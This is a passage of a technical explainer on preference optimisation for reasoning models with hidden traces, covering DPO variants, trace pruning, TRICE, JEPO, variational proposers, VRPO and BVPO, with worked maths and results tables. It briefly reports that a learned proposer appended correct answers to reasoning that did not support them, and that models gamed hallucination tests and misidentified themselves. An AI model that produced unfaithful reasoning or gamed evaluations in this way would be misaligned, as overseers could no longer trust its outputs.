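APO-zero also weights the two outputs separately. In the earlier wine example, a change of 0.01 per token gave the preferred output a log-ratio of 9.6 and the much longer rejected output a log-ratio of −26. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO then gives both outputs a weight of 0.03, down from 0.50 at the start. APO-zero starts both at 0.25 and reduces the preferred output's weight to 0.20 and the rejected output's to 0.06. A very long rejected trace therefore no longer stops the model from learning from the preferred one. However, errors common to both log-ratios no longer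 partly cancel, as they do in DPO's margin.

Hugging Face reports improvements in mathematics, science, code, chat and instruction following, but publishes no scores for this stage alone. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), puts the gain on instruction-following tests such as IFEval at 15 to 20 percentage points. This figure is secondhand, and because the stage trained both modes, it does not isolate the effect of the pairs with traces. The two projects differed in model size, loss function and starting point, any of which might explain why Olmo 3 saw small declines instead.

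SmolLM3 became worse on tests with very long inputs. The developers attributed this mainly to an earlier round of reasoning training, but the preference data was also limited to 24,000 tokens. They restored performance by averaging model parameters, with a weight of 0.9 on the models from the preference stage and 0.1 on an earlier checkpoint that handled long inputs well.

#### When another model wrote the traces

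In both projects, the model in training wrote neither half of the pair, so from the first update the joint ratio is a biased estimate of the marginal ratio. This bias matters less than it would if raters had compared the answers, because the ranking here applies to whole outputs, placing anything Qwen3 32B wrote above anything Qwen3 0.6B wrote. The joint probability is the right quantity for a preference of that kind.

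The rule's weakness is that it favours every feature that is more common in the stronger model's outputs, whether or not a user would want it. When Geng and Lambert moved the method into large training runs, the side effects included models introducing themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some models also scored better on hallucination tests yet seemed to hallucinate more in conversation, which Geng and Lambert traced to a bias towards long responses. A judge who read the answers could, in principle, have caught some of these problems.

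Text that the model did not generate also produces larger gradients. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% and samples the token itself, the gradient with respect to its raw token scores has an average squared length of about 0.02. If another model's trace contains the unlikely token instead, the squared length is about 1.96, roughly a hundred times as large. A trace with many such tokens can dominate an update.

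The preferred outputs were probably closer than the rejected ones to what the models already wrote. SmolLM3 had already learned to imitate traces by Qwen3-32B, and Olmo 3 Think had learned from QwQ-32B, a model from the same developer. Neither had learned from a 0.6-billion-parameter model like the one that wrote the rejected outputs. Much of the training signal may therefore have gone into making a weak model's habits less likely, even though the trained models seldom showed them. This is an inference from the datasets, and neither project measured it.

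Traces from an outside model, such as Qwen3 32B, can contain ways of solving a problem that the trained model would never have sampled. TPO can only change the probabilities of thoughts that already turn up in eight samples. Developers can also generate the outside pairs once and reuse them, whereas TPO needs new pairs for every round.

### Pairs that rank the traces

Other researchers have built pairs that compare the traces themselves, aiming for either better individual steps or fewer steps.

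#### Steps from a search tree

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, took their pairs from a search procedure called tree of thought. At each step, the model proposes ten possible next thoughts and rates each one "likely" or "impossible", depending on whether it seems to help answer the question. The search keeps the best five and continues from those until it reaches an answer. Each thought on the selected path becomes a preferred one, and the alternatives that branched off at the same point become rejected ones.

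Write $s$ for the steps up to the branch, $z^+$ for the preferred next step and $z^-$ for a rejected one. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^+ \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+ \mid x, s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^- \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^- \mid x, s)}\right)$$

Both continuations follow the same earlier steps, so those steps don't affect the margin. Unlike DPO on whole traces, this loss trains only on the two steps being compared, not on a correct warning about hot water that came before the branch. One search also yields pairs at every step instead of one pair per question.

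The experiments used Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on question answering, fact checking and arithmetic. Training improved accuracy over ordinary step-by-step prompting by 4.3% on average and by up to 9.7%. The trained models answered without tree search, yet on average they matched or beat it, and the search takes more than 50 times as long. Zhang and colleagues needed no correct answers for their training questions, so the preferences depend on the model's own evaluation of its thoughts. If the model rates a dead end as a promising step, training makes that mistake more common.

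These models, which were not large reasoning models, wrote a handful of steps after seeing four worked examples in the prompt. Searching ten alternatives at each step is manageable for traces this short, but a trace with hundreds of steps, including doubts, checks and changes of direction, would need far more computation and a much clearer definition of a step.

#### Short traces and long ones

By 2026, researchers who ranked traces were more often trying to shorten them. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model answer each mathematics question in a set 16 times. They kept only the questions it answered correctly every time, then paired the shortest output with the longest. Both outputs in each pair were correct, so correctness could not explain their ranking. Training on about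 800 examples for 50 steps was enough to shorten the model's outputs.

The rule uses the variation among a model's own traces. On these questions, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used about 7,000 tokens on average, but its shorter attempts, at about 2,200 tokens, were more than 90% accurate, and its longest were the least accurate. Hong and colleagues caution that length may not cause the errors, because a model also writes more on questions that are hard for it.

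Their loss needs no reference policy. Let $p$ be the exponential of an output's average log-probability per token, which is a kind of typical token probability. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p^+}{1-p^+} - \log\frac{p^-}{1-p^-}\right)$$

Without the second term, the loss would be $-\log p^+$, which is ordinary imitation of the short output. The second term subtracts the same quantity for the long output, so the loss compares the two. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, imitation alone reduced the average output from 4,223 tokens to 3,844, while DPO reduced it to 2,823 and the new loss to 2,033. Accuracy stayed between 91.0% and 92.2% throughout.

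Because $p$ is an average over tokens, an output four times as long does not count four times as much. However, the difference between the two terms is then no longer a margin of log-ratios, so the loss loses its link to a KL penalty. Only stopping training after 50 steps keeps the model near its starting point.

*ThoughtFold* creates short traces by removing steps from longer ones that led to correct answers. It then makes the model answer immediately from the steps that remain. A binary search first finds how much can be removed from the end of the trace. A second search removes steps from the middle, starting with those the model drew on least when writing its answer, as measured by attention weights. If the shortened trace still leads to the correct answer, it is preferred to the longer one. If it leads to a wrong answer, the longer trace is preferred, which discourages the model from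 skipping steps it needs.

The loss is DPO with a mask $M_t$, equal to 0 or 1, on every token of the trace and answer. In place of an output's full log-ratio, it uses

$$\beta \sum_t M_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})}$$

Suppose a correct trace has five steps and the model still answers correctly without step 3. The masked loss raises the probability of step 4 directly after step 2 and lowers the probability of step 3. The mask excludes everything else the two versions share, including the answer. If removing step 3 leads to a wrong answer, the loss penalises the jump to step 4 and the wrong answer, and reinforces only the correct answer in the full trace. *ThoughtFold* adds this loss to GRPO, which rewards correct answers during the same training run.

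The table gives results averaged over six mathematics benchmarks for Hong and colleagues, and over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA for *ThoughtFold*. All the models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 1.5B | 56.76% | 56.85% | 8,928 | 3,949 |
| Hong and colleagues | 7B | 69.50% | 69.17% | 6,832 | 3,188 |
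| ThoughtFold | 7B | 64.56% | 67.38% | 10,234 | 4,496 |
| GRPO alone | 7B | 64.56% | 66.30% | 10,234 | 10,256 |
| Reinforcement learning with a length penalty | 7B | 64.56% | 64.22% | 10,234 | 4,987 |

Both pruning methods cut output length by more than half with little or no loss of average accuracy, while GRPO alone left length almost unchanged. Accuracy did fall on some hard problems. The 7B model trained by Hong and colleagues dropped from 51.46% to 48.75% on AIME 2024, where it had used more than 13,000 tokens per problem before training. On GPQA Diamond, whose science questions are unlike the model's training data, it improved from 48.99% to 52.53% with less than half the tokens.

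*ThoughtFold* also appears to gain 2.82 points of accuracy, but GRPO alone accounts for 1.74 of them. The starting score looks low as well: *ThoughtFold* reports 85.8% on MATH-500 for the untrained model, while Hong and colleagues measured 92.2% for the same model. Using their figure would reduce the average gain to about 1.5 points. A plain length penalty also achieved most of the shortening, so the clearest advantage of the masked pairs is about three points of accuracy over that penalty at a similar length.

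#### Shorter traces and the user's preference

A rater who sees only the answers has no reason to prefer either response in these pairs, since both give the same correct result. In the marginal loss, two identical answers have the same log-ratio, so the margin and the gradient are both zero whatever the policy does. The model therefore learns only from the ranking of the traces. If the wine question had produced the same four sentences after 900 tokens and after 2,400, a pruning method would train on that pair, but comparing the answers would provide no training signal.

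Hong and colleagues repeated their training on questions that the model had got wrong in all 16 attempts, so even the preferred outputs were incorrect. Outputs on MATH-500 still became 26% shorter, and accuracy barely changed, at 92.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that the method tolerates wrong labels. It also means that the training produced a preference for brevity that did not depend on whether the answers were correct.

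Users may well prefer shorter traces too, because they mean less waiting and a lower bill. But training on that preference does not teach the model which kind of answer people prefer, such as four sentences or a list of eleven steps. Shorter traces might improve the answers indirectly. For example, Fu and colleagues found that reasoning models followed instructions better when training capped their responses at a lower length. The pruning studies tested mathematics, science and other questions with known answers, so they do not show whether people would prefer the resulting chat responses.

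The same dependence on known answers makes these methods hard to apply to ordinary requests. *ThoughtFold* has to check whether a shortened trace still leads to the correct answer, and advice about a stained jumper has no single correct answer. A developer could use a reward model to check whether the new advice scores as well as the old, but reward models make errors, and a long search for the shortest trace that keeps the score high would tend to select traces whose advice is scored too highly.

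## Estimating the answer's probability from several traces

Single-trace DPO estimates each answer's log-ratio from the one trace on file. A developer who had $n$ traces for the same answer, all drawn from the reference's posterior, could average the joint ratios first and take the logarithm afterwards:

$$\hat\rho_n(y) = \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_\theta(r_i, y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_i, y \mid x)}$$

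The logarithm of the average approaches the true log-ratio as $n$ grows, whereas averaging $n$ separate logarithms would reduce the scatter but leave the bias unchanged.

In the model with traces A and B, the joint ratio is 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. If two traces are sampled for the preferred answer, both are A with probability 0.64, one is A and the other B with probability 0.32, and both are B with probability 0.04. The averaged ratios are 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 respectively, so the average logarithm is 0.64 ln 1.4 + 0.04 ln 0.6 = 0.195. This is 0.020 below the true value of 0.215, compared with a shortfall of 0.048 for one trace.

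| Traces per answer | Shortfall, preferred | Shortfall, rejected | Bias of the margin | Standard deviation of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.019 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.17 |

The second trace does not change the bias of the margin, because both shortfalls drop by the same 0.028. The drops are equal only because this model is symmetric, but they show that less biased estimates for each answer need not give a less biased margin. The second trace does reduce the scatter, but a developer could get the same reduction, to 0.17, by averaging eight pairs with one trace per answer. Only reducing the bias requires several traces per answer, and here the bias was already small.

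The one-trace shortfall may not be small in a real model. Suppose the joint log-ratio is roughly normally distributed. If the shortfall is 0.02, four traces reduce the typical error in the ratio to 10%. If the shortfall is 2, as it could be for a long trace, reaching 10% takes about 5,400 traces.

Most research on using several traces has a simpler goal than preference training. The dataset gives one correct answer per question, and the goal is to raise $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with no rejected answer whose probability must be lowered. The methods differ mainly in where the traces come from.

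### Keeping traces that reach the answer

Phan and colleagues, whose gradient formula averages over the policy's posterior over traces, sampled that posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that repeatedly propose a random change to a sample and accept or reject it, so that in the long run the samples follow the desired distribution. Their method, TRICE, proposes a fresh trace $r'$ from the current model and accepts it in place of the stored trace $r$ with probability

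$$\min\left\{1, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, r')}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)}\right\}$$

In their tasks, a program reads the answer off the end of the trace, so each probability is either 0 or 1. The rule then reduces to keeping the new trace whenever it reaches the correct answer.

TRICE also learns from the failures. It subtracts $\beta$ times the gradient of the fresh trace's log-probability from each update (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO). This term, called a control variate, adds no bias because the gradient averages zero over the model's own traces. If the fresh trace is correct, it is also the stored one, and its update is multiplied by $1-\beta$. If it is wrong, the update makes it less likely. TRICE sets $\beta$ to the success rate on the other questions in the batch, so a model that is right 90% of the time makes only small updates on its successes, and the variance of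 the updates approaches zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

Phan and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They trained only a short sequence of numerical inputs placed before each question. The table shows accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied tasks, and on GSM8K. STaR, an earlier method, trains many times on one fixed set of the model's successful traces. Rejection sampling draws several fresh traces per question and averages the gradients of those that succeed.

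| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Training on answers without traces | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

The evidence for using more traces at once is mixed. Rejection sampling had to use fewer questions per batch to keep compute equal, and it finished eight points behind TRICE on BIG-Bench Hard but three points ahead on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues emphasise that it converged more slowly, which, despite its higher final score, is visible in their GSM8K training curves.

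Sampling a fixed number of traces per question is also inefficient, because nearly every trace fails on hard questions and most of the accepted traces come from easy ones. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) set the number for each question using its acceptance rate and the size of its gradients. They report that training on mathematics converged two to four times faster than with a fixed number.

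### A lower bound from the model's own traces

Tang and colleagues avoid the posterior altogether. Their method, JEPO, samples traces from the policy without regard to the answer and measures how probable each one makes the correct answer. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_\theta(r \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)\big]$$

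The two sides are equal if every trace makes the answer equally likely. With $n$ traces, JEPO averages the probabilities inside the logarithm, which gives a tighter bound:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{r_1,\dots,r_n}\left[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_i)\right]$$

After training, the policy in the two-trace model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of ln 0.62, or −0.48. The bound from one sampled trace is 0.7 ln 0.8 + 0.3 ln 0.2 = −0.64. Using two sampled traces raises the bound to −0.55, which reduces its gap from the true log-probability from 0.16 to 0.07.

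The gradient of the one-trace bound has two terms:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) \;+\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

The left-hand term is reinforcement learning on the trace, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the reward. The right-hand term is ordinary imitation of the correct answer, written after that trace. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the reward alone would lower the probability of every sampled trace, some more than others. JEPO therefore takes each trace's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other traces for the same question. This leave-one-out baseline does not depend on the trace whose reward it adjusts, so it adds no bias.

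For the $n$-trace bound, write $p_i$ for $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_i)$. The gradient estimate with its baseline becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} p_j - \log\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r_i \mid x) \;+\; \nabla_\theta \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i$$

The coefficient in brackets measures how much trace $i$ raised the estimate. If four traces give the answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, each good trace has a coefficient of +0.08 and the bad one has −0.21.

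More traces always tighten the bound, but they can make the trace gradient noisier. In the one-trace version, JEPO averages $n$ terms, so the variance of the estimate falls as $n$ grows. The $n$-trace version instead sums the terms, which all share the same logarithm. Without a baseline, that logarithm settles near a constant as $n$ grows, so the estimate is roughly that constant times the sum of $n$ random gradients, and its variance grows in proportion to $n$. The baseline removes most of this variance as long as no single trace dominates the average.

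With long answers, one trace often dominates the average probability. Suppose one of four traces contains a plan for the short wine answer, and the answer's log-probability given that trace is −16. The other three contain different plans, and the answer's log-probability given each of them is −60. The coefficient of the good trace is then about +43, and the others are −0.29 each. Tang and colleagues divide the coefficients by their standard deviation and clip them to between −1 and 1. They found this especially important because the raw values range so widely.

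In the main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on competition mathematics with four traces per update. The $n$-trace bound did noticeably better than the one-trace bound with the same number of traces. It also matched reinforcement learning on the test set, even though reinforcement learning used a program to check the model's answers. As $n$ increased from 1 to 8, accuracy improved for the same distance from the reference model.

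They also trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 questions, at least 40% of which the checking program could not verify. When a judge model marked the answers the program had failed to match, JEPO scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning. JEPO also gave reference mathematical proofs a higher probability than plain imitation did, but nobody assessed the proofs the models wrote.

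The best weighting of the two gradient terms depended on the data. For short answers, the imitation term worked best with a weight of at most 0.01, because a higher weight encouraged the model to memorise the answer regardless of the trace's conclusion. For proofs, the imitation term needed a weight of about 1. Tang and colleagues suspect that a trace for a short question contains the whole solution, while a trace for a proof is an outline that the model still has to turn into a proof. Chat answers are probably closer to proofs in this respect.

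JEPO also optimizes for one exact text. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards every equivalent way of writing the answer, so it made the models more accurate without making the reference answers more likely. This difference matters for preferences too, since a rater who likes the four sentences about the wine stain would presumably like most paraphrases just as much.

### Traces proposed by a model that knows the answer

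Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, train a second model, $q$, to propose traces after seeing both the question and the answer. Its traces are more likely to lead to the answer, but they are not the traces the policy would write, so each needs a correction. For a single correct answer and $K$ proposed traces, their bound is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{r_1,\dots,r_K \sim q}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\pi_\theta(r_k, y \mid x)}{q(r_k \mid x, y)}\right]$$

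This is an importance-weighted bound. Dividing by $q$ reduces the weight of traces that the second model proposes too often. If $q$ matched the policy's posterior exactly, every ratio would equal the marginal probability, so one trace would be enough. JEPO's bound is the case where $q$ does not depend on the answer. DPO's recorded trace also fits the formula, with the reference model's posterior as $q$.

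The ratio is hard to use with long traces. If the policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a log-probability just 0.01 higher than $q$ does, the ratio for the whole trace is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and one such trace dominates the average. Zhou and colleagues replace the trace's part of the ratio with its geometric mean per token, which is 1.01 in this example, accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) leaves out such ratios because their variance is extremely high on long traces. Its method weights each output by a reward instead of requiring a known answer, and scores about as well as GRPO on mathematics.

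A model that sees the answer can also attach it to reasoning that doesn't support it. Phan and colleagues tried a learned proposer before choosing TRICE, and in one run it copied the policy's usual reasoning almost to the end, then added the correct answer whether or not it followed. Yao and colleagues saw models do the same in preliminary experiments. To discourage this, Zhou and colleagues train $q$ on traces that the policy wrote without seeing the answer, weighted by how often each trace leads to a correct answer.

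The experiments started from Qwen base models and a dataset of 16,710 mathematics and coding problems with traces generated by stronger reasoning models. The baseline is trained to imitate those traces. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks and five covering code, science and general knowledge.

| Base model | Training | Mathematics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original traces | 51.35 | 40.40 |
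| Qwen3-4B | Original and proposed traces | 55.72 | 46.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | The same, but the proposer never sees the answer | 48.18 | 37.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original traces | 58.54 | 49.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original and proposed traces | 62.77 | 54.69 |

Showing the proposer the answer evidently matters, because without it the extra traces made the model worse than the baseline. To save computation, Zhou and colleagues generated eight traces per problem but added only the one with the highest weight to the original example, so these runs don't test averaging over many traces. Some of the gain may come from having two examples per problem. They tested the full weighted average on 1,000 problems, with $K$ between 1 and 32, and found that more traces tended to help.

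### What changes with preference pairs

The known-answer methods estimate one marginal probability per question. A preference pair requires four. A developer has to keep re-estimating the policy's two because they change at every update.

This takes a lot of compute even if the same traces serve both answers. In the wine example, the two traces average 1,650 tokens. Sampling eight fresh traces would mean generating 13,200 tokens for one pair at each update, then scoring both answers after every trace. With single-trace DPO, the policy generates nothing during training and scores 3,560 tokens for the pair.

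The developer would also learn very little from the fresh traces, because a trace that was not leading to the short wine answer gives that answer almost no probability. If TRICE held the original trace, which gives the answer a log-probability of −16, and proposed one that gives −60, it would accept the new trace with a probability of $e^{-44}$, less than one in $10^{19}$. The stored trace would effectively never change, so the method would be left with the same single trace as DPO.

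That original trace is the only good one available without extra sampling, but mixing it with fresh traces creates a new bias. It makes the answer look too likely, since it was included only because it led to that answer. Suppose the trained policy in the two-trace model writes the preferred answer itself, and a developer averages the answer's probability after the trace that produced it and after one fresh trace. The log estimate is then −0.42 on average, above the true −0.48, whereas two fresh traces give −0.55.

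A further difficulty is that lowering the bound for the rejected answer need not lower the answer's log-probability. Raising a lower bound eventually forces the log-probability up, since it can never lie below the bound, but nothing forces it down when the bound falls. Suppose a policy picks trace A and trace B equally often and gives the rejected answer a probability of 0.5 after each. The one-trace bound is −0.69. If training changes those probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the bound drops to −1.20. A preference loss that used this bound would count the change as progress, even though the policy still gives the rejected answer exactly half the time.

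A learned proposer could supply better traces for both answers, but Zhou and colleagues' most accurate way of weighting traces requires checking whether each one leads to a correct answer. For wine-stain advice, a developer would have to use the probability of the answer's text instead. In the 1,000-problem setting, using that probability directly gave a mathematics average of 43.0, compared with 45.4 for checking answers. Using the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities did about as well as checking, but that mean no longer estimates the answer's probability.

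Yao and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Zhong and others that comes closer to preference training. It trains a network to approximate the posterior over traces, then uses that network's responses for imitation or DPO. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the network supplies training outputs rather than estimates of the four marginals inside the loss. The experiments with TRICE, JEPO and variational reasoning used no preference pairs, so we cannot tell from them whether estimates from many traces would improve a preference loss.

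### The closest case: diffusion language models

In VRPO, a method for masked diffusion models, Zhu, Wang and colleagues replace the exact log-probabilities in the DPO loss with estimates of a lower bound on them. To estimate the bound for a response, they draw a random masking level (a "timestep"), hide tokens at that rate, and score the model's predictions for the hidden tokens, so the random element is the masking instead of a trace.

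Their analysis traces the added error in the loss to the variance of the estimate of $\beta$ times the margin. Besides the bound on the bias given earlier, they show that the added variance for each pair is at most four times the variance of that estimate. To reduce the estimate's variance, they draw more samples, use a new timestep for every sample instead of drawing several maskings at one timestep, and score the same masked text with both the policy and the reference.

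They trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on 350,000 preference pairs. The table compares the settings.

| Setting | Variance of the margin estimate | Variance of the gradient | GSM8K | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before VRPO | – | – | 78.6 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 sample | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 samples | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 samples | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
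| 4 samples, all at one timestep | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 samples, separate for each model | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

Lower variance does not reliably improve chat, the use for which preference data matters most. Going from one sample to eight contributed 3.2 of the 4.7 points gained on GSM8K but only 0.8 of the 4.3 gained on Arena-Hard, so most of the improvement in chat came with a single sample, when the estimate is noisiest. Drawing separate samples for each model raised the variance of the margin about a thousandfold and still gave the best Arena-Hard score in the table. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the separate samples may have exposed the model to more varied data.

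The policy and reference models can share reasoning traces in the same way, and single-trace DPO already does this. In the two-trace model, the log-ratio for the preferred answer has a standard deviation of 0.94 if a developer estimates the policy's marginal from one of the policy's own traces and the reference's marginal from a separate trace. The standard deviation falls to 0.34 when both models score the trace that produced the answer.

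Drawing more samples works less well for reasoning traces than for diffusion models. A new masking takes one pass over an existing response, and with eight samples per estimate, VRPO used less than 0.5% of LLaDA's pretraining compute. A reasoning model has to write each new trace token by token, and the trace will usually be irrelevant to the answer. VRPO also depends on the lower bound being close to the true log-probability, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues say holds for well-trained diffusion models. The one-trace bound for a long chat answer can be far too low, because most traces don't lead to that answer.

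When randomness comes in layers, a fixed sampling budget reduces variance most if each sample uses a new draw from the outermost layer. That layer is the timestep in VRPO's estimates and the pair in a preference dataset, where traces are sampled within each pair. So a developer who can get more comparisons cheaply, for instance from a reward model, should prefer many pairs with one trace each to fewer pairs with many traces, unless the bias is large. Human comparisons cost more, so extra traces for each rated answer would be more valuable with human data, if the developer could find traces that lead to that answer.

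## Mixing gradients with and without a trace: the BVPO method

A developer can also reduce the noise from sampled traces by doing part of the training without traces. Zhu and colleagues do this in Bias–Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO), which trains on two sets of preference pairs at once. In one set, the model reasoned before each answer, and in the other it answered immediately. A single pass gives the exact probability of an answer written without a trace, so the second set adds no trace noise. But the model normally runs with a trace, so the second set's gradient may point in a different direction from the marginal gradient.

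### Two sets of pairs

The first set is the one Zhu and colleagues used for ordinary DPO. For each prompt, the model generates five responses, ArmoRM scores their final answers, and the best and worst responses form a pair. The second set is made the same way, but with the trace switched off. To do this, Zhu and colleagues insert the marker that closes the trace right after the one that opens it, which leaves the trace empty and makes the model go directly to its answer.

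For the wine question, the first pair might be the four sentences and the eleven-step list, with 900 and 2,400 tokens of reasoning before them. The second pair would contain two new answers, because the model writes different things when it has not reasoned first. Call these answers $y'^+$ and $y'^-$, and write $\varnothing$ for the empty trace. The empty-trace loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_e = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m_e)\big], \qquad m_e = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'^+ \mid x, \varnothing)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'^+ \mid x, \varnothing)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'^- \mid x, \varnothing)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'^- \mid x, \varnothing)}$$

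BVPO adds the two losses with a mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the gradients mix in the same proportions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_e, \qquad g_c = \alpha\,g_t + (1-\alpha)\,g_e$$

Here $g_t$ is the single-trace gradient and $g_e$ the empty-trace gradient. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives DPO on sampled traces, and $\alpha = 0$ gives DPO on a model that never reasons.

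In the second set, each output begins with the closing marker, so the loss includes the marker's probability. This does not directly teach the model to skip its reasoning, because both outputs in a pair begin with the same marker after the same prompt, and the marker's contribution cancels in the margin and in the gradient.

The extra pairs take fairly little compute to process, because the three models' responses without a trace are about a third to a half as long as those with one. The developer also has to generate and score five more responses per prompt.

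### What the empty-trace gradient leaves out

In the model with traces A and B, the only trainable parameter was the log-odds of choosing A. That parameter has no effect when the model skips its trace, so the empty-trace gradient is zero. The marginal gradient at the first update was 0.30 (divided by $\beta$), so the bias of the empty-trace gradient is as large as the marginal gradient.

A real network uses the same parameters with and without a trace, so the bias is probably smaller. If raters prefer short, direct answers, an update that shortens answers written without a trace will probably also shorten those written with one. But if raters prefer answers that depend on carefully considering what the user wanted, the model can learn much less about how to reason from pairs without traces.

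The two sets also contain different answers. Even if a developer could sum over every trace, the marginal loss on $y'^+$ and $y'^-$ would have a different gradient from the marginal loss on $y^+$ and $y^-$. The bias of $g_e$ therefore comes from the difference in data as well as the difference in mode.

### The reduction in variance

Zhu and colleagues first prove that mixing reduces the noise that traces cause. Hold the preference pairs fixed and let only the traces vary. The empty-trace gradient then stays constant, and

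$$\mathrm{Var}_r(g_c) = \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}_r(g_t)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this part of the variance falls to a quarter.

The result is correct but weak, because it would still hold if $g_e$ were replaced by anything that does not depend on the traces, even a vector of zeros. Halving every gradient also cuts its variance to a quarter, but it halves the signal too. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, would largely undo the halving, because it divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. Mixing helps only if the empty-trace gradient adds some signal of its own.

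### The best mixing weight

A second theorem takes the bias into account by using the mean squared error. Let $b_t$ and $b_e$ be the biases of the two gradients relative to the marginal gradient. The error of the mixture is a quadratic function of $\alpha$ that curves upwards, so it has a single lowest point:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\|b_e\|^2 - b_t \cdot b_e + \mathrm{Var}(g_e) - \mathrm{Cov}(g_t, g_e)}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t - g_e\|^2}$$

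The variance and covariance are each summed over all parameters. If the formula gives a value below 0, the best allowed weight is 0, and if it gives a value above 1, the best allowed weight is 1. At the best allowed weight, the mixture's error is never larger than that of either gradient alone, and it is smaller than both if the formula gives a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The formula becomes much simpler when the single-trace gradient is unbiased and the two gradients are uncorrelated:

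$$\alpha^* = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(g_e)}{\mathrm{MSE}(g_e) + \mathrm{Var}(g_t)}$$

Each gradient then gets a weight in proportion to the other one's error.

In a simple example, the gradient has one entry, whose true value is 1. The single-trace estimate is right on average but has a variance of 4. The empty-trace estimate averages 0.5, so its bias is −0.5, and its variance is 0.25. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the best weight on the single-trace estimate is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11.

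| Mixing weight $\alpha$ | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty trace only) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.11 (best) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 1.125 |
| 1 (single trace only) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An equal mixture has much less error here than the single-trace gradient, but more than twice the error of the empty-trace gradient alone. Most of its advantage over the single-trace gradient comes from halving that gradient, since mixing in zeros instead of the empty-trace gradient would already reduce the error from 4 to 1.25.

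Under the same assumptions, $\alpha = 0.5$ is the best weight when the two gradients have equal errors. The resulting mixture beats either gradient alone as long as neither error is more than three times the other, so 0.5 is a sensible guess when all we know about the errors is that they are similar. In the example, one error is eight times the other, so a weight of 0.5 would not beat both gradients.

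Zhu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ in every experiment they report. Their guarantee applies to the best weight, so it does not cover those experiments. In practice, nobody can calculate the best weight from the formula, because both biases are measured relative to the marginal gradient, which cannot be computed.

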